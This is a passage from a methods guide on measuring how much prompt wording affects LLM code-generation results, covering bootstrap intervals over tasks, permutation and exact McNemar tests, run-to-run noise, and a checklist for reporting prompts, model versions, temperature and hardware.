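1. From the $N$ tasks, draw $N$ at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the wordings and runs of each drawn task together, and calculate the average wording effect.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

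If several tasks are variations of one exercise, the tester should draw whole exercises rather than individual tasks. The choice of unit can greatly affect the uncertainty interval. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, choosing among paraphrases by the model's confidence raised a robot's success rate by 10.0 percentage points. The interval was 3.2 to 16.8 points when they resampled individual attempts, but −1.6 to 22.0 when they also resampled the ten tasks. Because the second interval includes zero, the method might not help on other tasks.

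### Testing whether wording matters

A permutation test estimates how often a wording effect as large as the observed one would arise if the wording made no difference. The tester shuffles the wording labels among a task's programs and recalculates $W - B$ after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the observed one.

In the example, the 12 runs gave eight x, one y and three z. There are 1,980 distinct ways to arrange these among three wordings with four runs each, and 108 of them give an effect of at least 13/48. The p-value is 108/1,980, or 0.055, so this task alone gives only moderate evidence that wording matters. If another task had the same pattern, the p-value for both together would be about 0.007.

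For a full test, the tester shuffles labels separately within each task, averages the effects and repeats this about 10,000 times. Shuffling between tasks would be wrong, because programs for different tasks differ whatever the wording. If the runs were done in rounds, the labels should also stay within their round, so that a server change between rounds can't produce a false effect. A tester who compares several models also needs to adjust for the number of tests. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 10,000 permutations per comparison and makes this adjustment.

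With enough data, a permutation test will detect even a trivial difference between two wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also test whether the effect exceeds 0.02, the smallest they consider meaningful. When they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, the effect passed this stricter test in only two of their four types of task. They chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first model's results, which is a weakness because a tester should choose it in advance.

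For pass or fail results, the exact McNemar test compares two wordings on the same tasks. It ignores tasks with the same verdict under both wordings and checks whether the remaining tasks favour one wording. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare perfect stability rates under their two prompt templates. One difference of four percentage points had a p-value of 0.219, the value the test gives when five problems change in one direction and one in the other. With fewer than six changed verdicts, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

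The McNemar test shows whether one wording works better than another, not whether wording affects the results. In the Copilot study by Mastropaolo and colleagues, 38 verdicts depended on the wording, with 14 favoring one set of descriptions and 24 favoring the other. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14, so neither set was clearly better.

Some of those 38 changes may have come from run-to-run variation, so the tester also needs to know how many verdicts change when the wording stays the same. Li and colleagues ran one deterministic robot controller twice from the same 500 starting positions, and the outcome differed in 4% of cases. They attribute this to BF16 arithmetic on a busy machine. A software fault also made them repeat some baseline runs, and the success rates differed by 0.8 points for one controller and 2.0 for another. A wording effect of that size would be hard to distinguish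 from noise.

### What to report

A report should let someone else repeat the test or reanalyse its results. It should include:

- **Exact prompts:** every wording, the system prompt and any other context, with a note of who checked that the wordings ask for the same program.
- **Model version:** the name in the request and the name in the provider's response. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of generated business code, records both for every output. One provider replaced its leading model on the day of the experiment, and another withdrew a model before it began.
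- **Requested and honoured temperature:** what the tester asked for and what the system applied, along with the seed and other decoding settings. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, marks results with an asterisk if they include models that don't accept temperature zero.
- **Dates and times:** when each run took place, and how the tester ordered the runs.
- **Hardware and software:** the processor type and count, number format, serving software and batch settings for a self-run model, or any backend identifier from a hosted one.
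- **Raw outputs:** every complete response, including refusals, failures and retries.
- **Comparison rule:** how the tester extracted the code, which inputs and time limits applied, and what counted as a match.
- **Results by task:** $W$, $B$, $W - B$ and the number of runs for each task, with confidence intervals for the averages.

An API can accept a temperature setting and then ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, notes that OpenAI rejects direct requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models, while the same requests succeed through OpenRouter but the setting has no effect. The study also checked DeepSeek's R1 by sending one prompt twice at a requested temperature of zero. Two different answers wouldn't prove that the setting was ignored, because batching can change the output even under greedy decoding. A better check is to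 choose a prompt whose output varies at the default temperature, then send it 20 times at the default and 20 times at zero. If the outputs agree no more often at zero, the system is probably ignoring the setting.
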